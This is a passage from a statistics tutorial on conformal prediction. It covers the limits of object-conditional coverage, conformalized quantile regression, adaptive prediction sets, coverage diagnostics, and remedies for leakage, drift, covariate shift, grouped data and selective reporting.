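Rafe and Das are right that small groups make each threshold less reliable. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 4.9 points with 32 calibration examples, the size of their smallest group, and 1.6 points with 355. The compromise reduces this variation and had the smallest range of group averages, at 3.4 points, but it loses the guarantee.

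### Why coverage at every object is impossible

It might seem that the user could keep making the groups smaller until each contained a single object. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that this cannot work, and Vovk proved a closely related result. Suppose a regression method guarantees object-conditional coverage of $1-\alpha$ for all distributions. Then, whatever the actual distribution,

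$$\mathbb{P}\big(C(x) \text{ has infinite length}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every object $x$ that has no probability mass of its own. An object has mass if there is a positive probability of seeing exactly that object again. A blood type has mass, but an exact weight, measured without rounding, does not.

The argument is that data cannot rule out unusual outcomes for inputs they do not include. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the method learns from 1,000 house sales, and a range of floor areas is so narrow that only one house in ten million falls inside it. The 1,000 sales almost certainly include no house in that range.

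Now suppose that, for houses in this range, the method had a 15% chance of returning a set with a total length of at most 100,000 dollars. In a second world, identical except that prices in this range are spread evenly over a billion dollars, the data would almost always look the same, so the method would still return such short sets about 15% of the time. These sets would nearly always miss the true price, so the error rate in the range would be about 15%. But the method guarantees an error rate of at most 10% in every world, so it can return sets of finite length at most 10% of the time.

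Vovk shows that the bound cannot be improved. A method that ignores the data and returns the whole real line with probability $1-\alpha$, and the empty set otherwise, has exactly the required coverage at every object. In classification, coverage at every object requires each label to be in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so at 90% coverage with ten classes the average set contains at least nine labels.

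A weaker guarantee can still require wider intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* considers a guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A simple way to achieve it is to run the ordinary method at error rate $\alpha\delta$, because even if all the errors fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, this means using 99.5% intervals, which are 43% wider than 95% intervals if the prediction errors are normally distributed. The paper proves that no method can achieve this guarantee with substantially shorter intervals on average.

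Several weaker aims remain possible:

- The user can guarantee coverage for a fixed list of groups, as in Mondrian prediction. Lei and Wasserman divide the objects into small cells and guarantee coverage in each one.
- The guarantee can extend to a restricted family of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. The intervals must get wider as the family becomes more complex.
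- If the distribution is smooth, coverage at each object can approach the target as the amount of data grows. Lei and Wasserman achieve this by shrinking the cells, while keeping marginal coverage at every sample size.
- Exact object-conditional coverage is possible for someone willing to assume a specific model, such as a linear model with Gaussian noise.

### Conformalized quantile regression

A well-chosen score can make coverage more even across objects, though it adds no new guarantee. Coverage can also be uneven because of a poor score, even when all objects are equally hard to predict. In an example from Lei and Wasserman, the object and label are independent standard normal variables, so ±1.645 is a suitable 90% interval for every object. If the score is low where the object and label are jointly probable, the accepted pairs form a disc of radius 2.15 around the origin. The interval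 is then ±2.15 at $x = 0$, where it covers 97% of labels, and ±0.78 at $x = 2$, where it covers 56%. It is empty when $|x| > 2.15$.

Dividing the residual by a predicted error size is one way to adapt the width. Another is *conformalized quantile regression*, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019. It starts from two models instead of one. The lower model $\hat\ell(x)$ estimates the value that the label falls below with probability $\alpha/2$, and the upper model $\hat u(x)$ estimates the value that it exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The user fits both on the proper training set. The score is the distance by which the label falls outside the estimated range, and it is negative for labels inside:

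$$s(x, y) = \max\{\hat\ell(x) - y,\ y - \hat u(x)\}, \qquad C(x) = [\hat\ell(x) - \hat q,\ \hat u(x) + \hat q].$$

Suppose the models estimate a range of 18 to 24 for a house, in units of 10,000 dollars. If it sells for 22, the score is −2, and if it sells for 25, the score is 1. Let the sorted scores of nine calibration houses be

−2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.7.

At $\alpha = 0.2$ the threshold is the eighth score, 0.9. A new house with an estimated range of 18 to 24 gets the interval [17.1, 24.9], and an unusual one with a range of 40 to 70 gets [39.1, 70.9]. If the estimated ranges had been too wide, the threshold would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

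Calibration moves every end point by the same amount, so nearly all the variation in width comes from the quantile models. If the models estimate the right range for ordinary houses but too narrow a range for unusual ones, no single correction is right for both. The method guarantees only marginal coverage.

In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared conformalized quantile regression with the plain residual on simulated data. The input ranged from −1 to 1, and the noise was about five times as large at the ends as in the middle. With such noise, a constant-width 90% interval covers almost all labels in the middle but only about 66% at the ends. Coverage at a given input differed from the target by an estimated average of 7.6 percentage points with the plain residual and 1.5 with conformalized quantile regression.

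In a comparison of many conformal methods on 12 real regression data sets, the methods designed to even out coverage deviated least from the target coverage, but more even coverage often came with larger prediction sets.

### Adaptive prediction sets

In classification, the score of one minus the predicted probability gives small sets on average but neglects hard objects. *Adaptive prediction sets* use a score based on cumulative probability instead. The predictor ranks the classes from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities of all classes ranked above the candidate, plus a random part of the candidate's own:

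$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' \text{ ranked above } y} \hat p(y' \mid x) + U\,\hat p(y \mid x),$$

where $U$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each example.

This score evens out coverage because its distribution is the same for every object when the predicted probabilities are correct. For example, if an object's three classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, the true label is the first class with probability 0.50, and its score is then uniform between 0 and 0.50. The true label is the second class with probability 0.41, and its score is then uniform between 0.50 and 0.91. The third class covers the range from 0.91 to 1 in the same way, so the true label's score is uniform between 0 and 1 overall. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold is close to $1-\alpha$, and so is the coverage for every object.

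The next table compares the two scores at 80% coverage. It assumes three equally common kinds of objects, correct probabilities, a very large calibration set, and random tie-breaking that makes overall coverage exact for both scores.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Coverage, one minus probability | Labels per set | Coverage, adaptive | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 97% | 1.00 | 80% | 0.82 |
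| 0.50, 0.41, 0.09 | 91% | 2.00 | 80% | 1.73 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 52% | 1.52 | 80% | 2.38 |
| Average | 80% | 1.51 | 80% | 1.64 |

The adaptive sets are 9% larger on average, and their size now reflects how difficult the object is. But the easiest kind of object gets an empty set 18% of the time, because reducing its coverage from 97% to 80% requires sometimes leaving out the obvious answer. Many users prefer to keep the most probable class in every set, which raises coverage for easy objects above the target.

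Real classifiers rarely output correct probabilities, so the argument for even coverage usually fails, but the marginal guarantee still holds. The threshold is a rough check on the probabilities. If it is well above $1-\alpha$, true labels tend to rank lower than the probabilities imply, so the classifier is overconfident overall. A threshold close to $1-\alpha$ is less informative, because overconfidence on some objects can cancel underconfidence on others.

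### Detecting uneven coverage

The simplest test is to calculate coverage separately for each important group in the test set, with a margin of error. This finds problems only in groups that someone thought to check. A diagnostic that Braun and colleagues first published in December 2025 searches for coverage problems automatically.

They turn the problem into classification. For each test example, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the prediction set contains the true label and 0 if not. The user trains a classifier $h$ to predict $Z_i$ from the object. If coverage is $1-\alpha$ at every object, nothing about an object helps to predict a miss, and no classifier can beat the constant prediction $1-\alpha$. A classifier that does beat it has found unevenness. With $t$ test examples, the version that Braun and colleagues recommend is

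$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \operatorname{sign}\big(h(X_i) - (1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z_i - (1-\alpha)\big),$$

which estimates the average distance between coverage at an object and the target. Cross-validation ensures that each example is scored by a classifier trained without it.

Suppose the target is 90% and the classifier predicts below-target coverage for 200 of 1,000 test objects. If the prediction sets contain the true label for 140 of those 200 objects (70%) and 760 of the other 800 (95%), the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8 points. An imperfect classifier makes the estimate too low on average, so a result near zero does not prove that coverage is even. The estimate can also be positive when coverage is even, because a predictor with 88% coverage for every object is still 2 points below the target.

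Braun and colleagues compared diagnostics on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. They used 1,500 test examples and two predictors, one with constant-width intervals and one with exactly 90% coverage at every object.

| Diagnostic | Constant width | Perfectly even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from the target | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Classifier-based estimate | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
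| Average gap over clusters of similar objects | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage in any strip of the input space | 74% | 79% |

The cluster method hardly distinguishes the two predictors, because clusters formed from eight inputs mix easy and hard objects. The strip method tries many directions and reports the worst strip it finds, so even when coverage is perfect it finds a strip where coverage is low by chance. Braun and colleagues also tested three diagnostics that look for a relationship between coverage and set size. None detected anything for the constant-width predictor, since all its sets have the same size.

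The choice of classifier also affects how much unevenness is recovered. On eight real data sets, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered about twice as much as clustering. LightGBM took 2.4 seconds per 1,000 test examples, and Braun and colleagues suggest it as the default.

### How useful is a guarantee that holds for any model?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts in 2024 that the marginal guarantee is not worth much. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarizes the objections. Users want to know about the case in front of them, not the average case. The guarantees apply to coverage, not to the width of the prediction sets. And if a bad decision can be corrected later, being able to correct it matters more than whether the prediction set was right. Recht also wrote that the guarantee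 "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions", because it holds equally well for them.

The usual reply is that users can recognize a poor model by its large prediction sets. The survey experiment supports this. A baseline that used only the overall frequency of each answer averaged 3.74 labels per set, compared with 3.24 for XGBoost, at about the same coverage. But the user needs something to compare with, since 3.74 labels out of five could also be the best any model can do.

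When the width is constant, this reply works only for the model as a whole. Suppose a price model has normal errors with a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars for 95% of houses, and errors too large for any reasonable interval to contain the price for the other 5%. To reach a 90% target, the intervals must contain the prices of 94.7% of the ordinary houses, so the margin grows from 16,400 to 19,400 dollars. Every interval is 18% wider than it would be without the useless predictions. A user might notice the extra width, but the intervals don't show which houses the model cannot price, and they never contain the prices of those houses.

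Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, puts a number on what constant-width methods give up. The argument concerns forecasts that give a full probability distribution for the label by placing the same distribution of errors around every prediction. Let $R = Y - \hat f(X)$ be the residual. A forecast's *log score* is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the label that occurred. With unlimited calibration data, Cotton proves that

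$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log score of the true distribution}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{log score of the pooled forecast}] = I(R; X),$$

where the *mutual information* $I(R; X)$ measures how much the object reveals about the residual. It is zero only if errors have the same distribution for every object. More calibration data cannot reduce it, and neither can any other adjustment that treats all objects alike.

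For the ordinary and unusual houses at the start of this section, the gap is about 0.06. Cotton interprets such a gap as a betting profit. Someone who knew which houses were unusual and bet against odds based on the pooled errors could increase their money by about 6% per bet in the long run.

Cotton's result applies to the plain residual score, not to conformal prediction in general. Cotton exempts group-wise calibration, conformalized quantile regression and other methods that adapt to the object. Cotton also accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal when coverage is the goal, as in drawing up a shortlist. For other goals, the practical advice is to model how the errors vary before calibrating, because calibration cannot supply that information.

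Adaptive sets strengthen the reply to Recht, but it still depends on the model, because a bad estimate of the error size can make intervals narrow where they should be wide. Hullman accepts Recht's points about the guarantee but argues that usefulness depends on the decision and the alternatives. For example, a doctor diagnosing a skin condition might get a fixed number of suggestions from a neural network, or a conformal set that grows when the case is unclear. The conformal set could remind a hurried doctor of an overlooked diagnosis or distract them with irrelevant ones. In a comment on the post, researchers report a pre-registered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. That result supports using sets that vary in size, which constant-width intervals do not.

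Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the right way to represent uncertainty for people who want to maximize their *value at risk*, the payoff they can count on with a chosen probability. The best policy is to choose the action with the highest worst-case payoff across the labels in the set. If the set contains the true label with probability 90%, the decision maker gets at least that payoff with probability 90%. With only marginal coverage, however, this 90% is an average over all patients, and the policy could fail far more often for the patients under 25.

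## Checking exchangeability and acting when it fails

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable once the trained model is fixed. This condition fails when calibration examples leak into training, when the data change after calibration, when examples come in groups or depend on each other over time, or when the user reports only some cases. Each failure needs its own remedy. Data can show that exchangeability has failed but can never confirm that it holds.

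### Leakage from the calibration set

If a calibration example influences the model, its error is usually smaller than the error on a new example, and the threshold comes out too low. This happens when the user fits the model on calibration examples, stops training at the point where the calibration error is lowest, or picks the score that gives the shortest intervals on the calibration set. Feature selection can cause the same problem, and is easy to overlook because it often happens before anyone splits the data. If a user keeps the 20 of 1,000 meaningless features that correlate best with all the labels, a model fitted only on the proper training set will still seem to predict the calibration labels.

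When calibration examples have leaked into training, their scores are usually smaller than those of untouched test examples, so test coverage falls short by more than chance would explain. Recalibrating on fresh examples fixes this. The model doesn't need retraining, because the leaked examples do no harm once they no longer set the threshold.

Using only training data or separate tuning data to make every modelling choice prevents the problem. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, did this with neural networks that predict radiation doses. They used the loss on 40 validation patients to decide when to stop training, and calibrated on patients from a separate group of 100.

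Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Suppose 20% of the calibration examples have a near-copy in the proper training set, and the model has memorized the copies, so its errors on these examples are almost zero. At a 90% target, the threshold then covers only 87.5% of the other examples, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.9$. Coverage is also 87.5% on new examples that have no copies in the training set, and it falls to 80% if half of the calibration examples have copies. A test set from the same shuffle doesn't reveal this, because it contains the same share of copies and its coverage is about 90%.

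The user should remove copies before splitting, or keep all copies of an example on the same side of the split. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each example. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) used hashes to compare the calibration and test sentences of a language-processing system and found three shared lines, all formatting. The same check should cover the training set. Hashes don't detect near-copies, so the user can also find the closest training object for each calibration object and inspect the closest pairs by eye.

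### Change over time or place

Suppose a model's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 when the user calibrates it, so a 90% interval extends 1.645 on either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation later grows to 1.5, coverage falls to

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{1.5}\right) - 1 \approx 0.73,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.75 instead, coverage rises to 97% and the intervals are wider than necessary. A drift in the labels also does harm. If prices rise until the model underestimates them by one standard deviation on average, coverage falls to 74%. Adding more old calibration examples doesn't help, because they only estimate the wrong threshold more precisely.

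Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured how non-exchangeable data affect coverage. They used full conformal prediction with a 90% target to predict electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 time points over two and a half years. Coverage was 85.2% when they processed the data in time order and 89.9% when they shuffled the data first. Most of the shortfall came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier.

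Shuffling the data before splitting it hides drift, because the calibration and test sets then contain the same mix of periods. A user who will apply the model to future data should calibrate on the most recent examples before some date and test on examples after it.

The order in which labels arrive can also create a shift. On election night, some counties report earlier than others, partly because of time zones. Barber and colleagues simulated this with the 2020 US presidential election, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 others. Ordinary full conformal intervals contained the true change in only 74.3% of those 1,957 counties.

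The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on labelled examples from the new period or place. This takes far fewer labels than retraining, often only a few hundred. Retraining is still worthwhile if the model has become inaccurate, because recalibration restores coverage only by widening the intervals.

### Weighting when only the objects change

Sometimes the new objects have no labels yet, but the user has good reason to think that only the mix of objects has changed, not how labels depend on them. Statisticians call this change *covariate shift*. For example, a bank might value more country houses than it used to, while houses of each kind still sell for the same prices. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores.

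The weights use the *likelihood ratio* $w(x)$, which says how many times as common the object $x$ is in the new population as in the calibration population. For a new object $x$, calibration example $i$ gets the weight

$$v_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)} .$$

The threshold $\hat q(x)$ is the smallest calibration score for which the calibration examples with scores at or below it have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The new example has weight $w(x)$ divided by the same sum, and its score is treated as infinite, so the threshold is infinite if the calibration examples' total weight is less than $1-\alpha$. When all the ratios are equal, every weight is $1/(n+1)$ and the threshold is the ordinary one.

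Only one step of the proof changes under covariate shift. If we know the $n+1$ examples but not which is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each example's probability of being the new one is proportional to its likelihood ratio.

Suppose that, of the nine calibration houses with errors 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.6 and 5.0, those with errors 2.2, 2.9 and 5.0 are in the country. If country houses were a third of the old population and are two thirds of the new one, $w$ is 2 for country houses and 0.5 for the rest. For a new country house, the sum in the denominator is $3 + 6 + 2 = 11$: 3 from the other six calibration houses, 6 from the three country ones and 2 from the new house. At 80% coverage, the weights of the scores up to the threshold must add up to at least 8.8. The weights of the scores up to 3.6 add up to only 7, so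 the threshold is 5.0 instead of the ordinary 3.6. At 85% coverage, the weights must add up to at least 9.35, but those of all nine scores add up to only 9, so the interval is infinite.

Users rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled objects by training a classifier to distinguish calibration objects from new ones. If the classifier gives an object probability $\hat p(x)$ of being new, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimates $w(x)$ up to a constant factor, which cancels in the weights.

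Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target. Without a shift, split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage. When they resampled the test set to favour certain objects, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. The artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, which favoured that method. The random forests sometimes gave an object a probability of 1 of being new, which made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99. The coverage guarantee is only approximate when the ratios are estimated.

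### What weighting costs

When few calibration examples resemble the new ones, a small number of scores determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_{i} w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{i} w(X_i)^2},$$

which is 6 for the nine houses. On the wing data, coverage varied between splits about as much as it did for an unweighted predictor calibrated on $\hat n$ examples.

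*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) works out how much covariate shift weakens the coverage guarantee for a single calibrated predictor. In the main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the new one. Its members have a likelihood ratio of about 21, and everyone else has a ratio of 0.99. A guarantee based on the largest ratio is as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves a stronger guarantee that depends mainly on the average ratio among the fraction $\alpha$ of new cases with the highest ratios. This average is 5.2 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

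Some loss is unavoidable. Pournaderi also proves that for any threshold rule there are scores for which coverage strays from the target by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(X)^2]\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

where the expectation is over calibration objects. It equals 1.2 in the example, so the minimum cost there is small. This agrees with the rule of thumb, because $\hat n$ is close to $n/\mathbb{E}[w(X)^2]$ in large samples.

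Weighting does not guarantee coverage within the subgroup, because the guarantee is still marginal and a calibration set of 1,000 would probably contain no members of the subgroup. If the new population includes objects that never occur in the calibration population, no weights can restore the guarantee.

Weighting by objects also fails if the labels for given objects have changed, as when all house prices rise. But if only the shares of known categories have changed, a separate threshold for each category is enough. For example, label-wise calibration keeps its coverage when spam becomes more common, as long as spam and ordinary email each look the same as before.

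### A bound on the coverage lost

Barber and colleagues limit the damage from any violation of exchangeability, including ones nobody has identified. The bound uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the distribution of the score sequence $(S_1, \dots, S_{n+1})$ and its distribution after the $i$-th score and the new one swap places. Then

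$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

The proof for split conformal prediction is short. Call a score high if it exceeds the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ scores can be high, and the prediction set misses the label only if the new score is high. Swapping the new score with $S_i$ puts $S_i$ last and changes the probability that the last score is high by at most $d_i$, so the probability of a miss is at most $\mathbb{P}(S_i \text{ is high}) + d_i$. Averaging this inequality over all $n+1$ positions gives the bound.

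If the scores are independent and the distributions of $S_i$ and $S_{n+1}$ are a distance $d$ apart, $d_i$ is at most $2d - d^2$. For errors whose standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, $d$ is about 0.19, so the bound on the coverage loss is 35 percentage points, while the true loss is 17. The bound is more useful for showing that small changes do little harm than for predicting the effect of a large one.

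It also suggests a remedy for gradual drift, which is to give older scores less weight. With fixed weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1 for the new example, the most that coverage can lose becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

A common choice is $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$, with $\rho$ slightly below 1. If the examples are independent and the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per step, the coverage loss is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$, which is two percentage points for $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. If the distribution instead changed suddenly $t$ steps ago, the loss is at most $\rho^t$, which is about 5 percentage points for $\rho = 0.99$ and $t = 300$.

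Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights must not depend on the data. With such weights, the full guarantee still holds if the data are exchangeable, but the effective sample size is smaller, about 200 examples for $\rho = 0.99$ however long the history is.

Barber and colleagues tried this with $\rho = 0.99$ on simulated data and the electricity data, using full conformal prediction and a linear model. For the results in the last column, they also gave recent examples more weight when fitting the model.

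| Data (90% target) | Ordinary: coverage, width | Weighted scores: coverage, width | Weighted scores and model: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity, in time order | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9%, 0.639 | 90.8%, 0.652 | 90.8%, 0.663 |

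Weighting the scores recovers most of the coverage but widens the intervals. Also updating the model makes the intervals narrower than the ordinary ones wherever the data drift.

### Grouped data

Data from one patient, such as pixels from a scan or measurements from repeated visits, are more alike than data from different patients. If a user splits visits at random, most patients have visits in both the training and calibration sets. Suppose a blood-pressure model estimates each training patient's usual level perfectly, and the remaining noise has standard deviation 1. Calibrating on other visits by the same patients gives a margin of 1.645 at 90% coverage. The model has no data on a new patient's usual level, so if usual levels also vary with standard deviation 1, the errors for new patients have standard deviation 1.41 and coverage is only 76%.

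The unit to split is whatever will be new when the predictor is used. If it will serve new patients, all the data from one patient must go to the same side of the split. If it will serve new hospitals, all the data from one hospital must stay together.

Splitting by patient is not enough if the user then pools the visits as separate calibration examples. Suppose there are ten calibration patients with 100 visits each, and a patient's score is the same at every visit. At a 95% target, the threshold is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the patient with the largest score. A new patient's score falls at or below that threshold with probability 10/11, or about 91%. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 independent scores, and these data contain only ten.

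Brodeur and colleagues faced this problem with radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Their model predicts the dose in every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a patient's body. They used 200 patients for training and 40 for validation, and held out 100. They split the held-out patients at random 25 times, each time using 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. Pooling the voxels would have given an enormous calibration set but no valid guarantee. Calibrating each voxel position separately would have been valid but of little use, because the same position can be inside one patient's head and outside another's body.

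They gave each patient a single score instead. One version uses the largest error in any voxel, so with 90% probability the intervals contain the true dose in every voxel of a new patient. The other uses the 90th percentile of the patient's errors, so with 90% probability the intervals contain the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels. Both achieved coverage close to 90%. With the largest error, the median interval was 44 to 56 gray wide, depending on the region of the body. With the percentile, it was about 18 gray wide. The prescribed dose to the main tumour region was 70 gray, so the intervals based on the largest error give very little information about the dose. Separate percentile thresholds for each region narrowed the intervals in the tumour regions to 8.6 gray.

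*Hierarchical conformal prediction* is better when the user wants a set for one observation from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. The user splits the data by group, and each of the $G$ calibration groups gets a total weight of $1/(G+1)$, shared equally among its observations. The remaining $1/(G+1)$ is assigned to an infinite score. With ten patients as the calibration groups and a 95% target, that share is 9%, more than the permitted 5%, so the method returns an infinite interval instead of a misleading one. The guarantee assumes that the groups are exchangeable, and so are the observations within each group. Coverage can be too high when there are few groups.

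The standard version can't use observations already collected from the new group. Mallick and colleagues extend it to use them, as when a survey has completed a few interviews in a new area. They use about half of these observations to adapt the predictions to the group and the rest for calibration. Because the new group is incomplete, it is no longer symmetric with the others. To restore the symmetry, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen group, which is then left out of calibration. This requires a group's size to be unrelated to its other characteristics.

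### Time series without drift

Successive values in a time series depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable even if nothing drifts. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, found that ordinary split conformal prediction often works well anyway. They simulated the series

$$Y_t = \lambda Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal noise and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the dependence. In each of 10,000 runs, they used 1,000 points for training and 500 for calibration, and predicted one further value from the previous 11. They used conformalized quantile regression with a 90% target and three kinds of model. Coverage stayed above 89% for values of $\lambda$ up to 0.99, and large losses appeared only from about 0.999.

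When the series is stable, the calibration scores and the new score have the same distribution, so the threshold estimates the right quantile. The models also take recent values as inputs, which removes much of the dependence from their errors. If $Y_t$ is $\lambda Y_{t-1}$ plus independent noise, the errors of a model that predicted $\lambda Y_{t-1}$ exactly would be the noise terms.

The dependence that remains acts like a smaller calibration set, since neighbouring scores partly repeat each other. Oliveira and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

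$$1 - \alpha - \varepsilon_{\text{cal}} - \delta_{\text{cal}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ bounds the difference between the fraction of calibration scores below a given level and the true probability of a score below that level, except with probability $\delta_{\text{cal}}$. The last term measures how much the new example still depends on the training data. If dependence fades with time, distant parts of the series are almost independent, so lengthening the calibration set adds new information and reduces $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$.

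The theorem's bound on coverage loss is far larger than the loss seen in the simulations. Even for independent data, with 500 calibration examples and $\delta_{\text{cal}} = 0.01$, the bound is 8.3 percentage points, although the true loss is close to zero. With 50,000 examples, the bound is 1.7 points.

Oliveira and colleagues found similar results with minute-by-minute prices of the euro, oil and a US share index in 2021. When they recalibrated continually on the latest 500 minutes, coverage over the year was at least 89.5% for all three, but it fell to between 87.1% and 88.9% in volatile periods. Calibrating on 5,000 minutes raised coverage in those periods to between 89.3% and 89.9%. A longer window is better only if drift has not made the older data unrepresentative.

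### Drift that continues

When the data keep changing and labels arrive promptly, the user can adjust the error rate after every prediction. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - M_t),$$

where $M_t$ is 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the label and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the next error rate by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives the guarantee that after $T$ steps the share of misses is at most

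$$\alpha + \frac{\alpha + \gamma}{\gamma T},$$

whatever the data do. With these settings it is at most 11.1% after 1,000 steps.

This applies to the long-run average of the misses, so several sets in a row can still miss the label just after a change. Fang proves that without assumptions about the shifts, no method with bounded sets can control the error rate of each individual set. The predictor must produce each set before seeing the label, and an unforeseen jump can put the label outside almost any set.

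### Selecting cases after calibration

The guarantee holds on average over all new cases from the calibrated population. If a user reports only the cases where the prediction looks confident, those cases form a different population, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to them. With two classes, for example, single-label sets are usually wrong more often than prediction sets overall.

Selecting narrow intervals can do the same. Suppose all errors are normal with standard deviation 1, but a useless difficulty model assigns each object an error size of 0.5 or 2 at random. With the scaled score and a 90% target, half of the intervals extend 1.28 on either side of the prediction and half extend 5.13. Overall coverage is 90%, but the narrow intervals cover only 80% of their labels. A company that publishes valuations only when the interval is narrow would have an error rate of 20% instead of the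 advertised 10%.

If the selection rule uses only the object and the trained model, the user can apply the same rule to the calibration examples and compute the threshold from those that pass. The guarantee then applies to the selected cases. A rule that compares new cases with each other, such as keeping the ten narrowest intervals of the day, needs more care. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this problem under the name "selective coverage".

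Selection can also affect the calibration set. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the scores in its calibration set may not represent the applicants it refused.

### What the data can reveal

Before any labels arrive, the user can train a classifier to distinguish the new objects from the calibration objects. If it does better than chance on examples it has not seen, the objects have changed. The user can also check the model's confidence. Kotte's scores depend only on how confident the system is in its own output, so the "coverage" that Kotte reports is the share of texts with high enough confidence and does not measure how often the output is right. A drop in this share can still warn the user that the texts have changed. With thresholds set on news, the share fell from 86.5% on other news to 64.8% on Twitter posts and 59.0% on Wikipedia text.

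Once labels arrive, the user can compare the new scores with the calibration scores, for example by re-splitting the pooled scores at random many times, as when testing the code, and checking whether coverage on the actual split is unusual. Kotte did this with 1,000 calibration scores, 500 test scores and 200 re-splits. At a 90% target, average coverage over the re-splits was 90.2%, close to the target as it would be for any shuffled pool. Coverage on the actual split was 86.0%, about 2.2 standard deviations below that average. At a 95% target, coverage on the actual split was 90.6%, about 3.4 standard deviations below the re-split average, so the calibration and test sentences probably differ in distribution.

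The most direct check once the model is in use is to count misses, the cases where the prediction set leaves out the true label. With a large calibration set and independent errors at a 10% rate, 100 labelled cases contain 20 or more misses about 0.2% of the time. If coverage has dropped to 73%, an alarm set at 20 misses goes off about 96% of the time. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes roughly 2,000 labelled cases.

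Someone who repeats such a test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Fang avoids this with *confidence sequences*, which bound the average error rate so far. With a chosen probability, the bounds hold at all times at once, so the user can check as often as they like. Fang also recommends tracking a recent window as well as the whole history, because a week with many errors hardly changes an average over several months.

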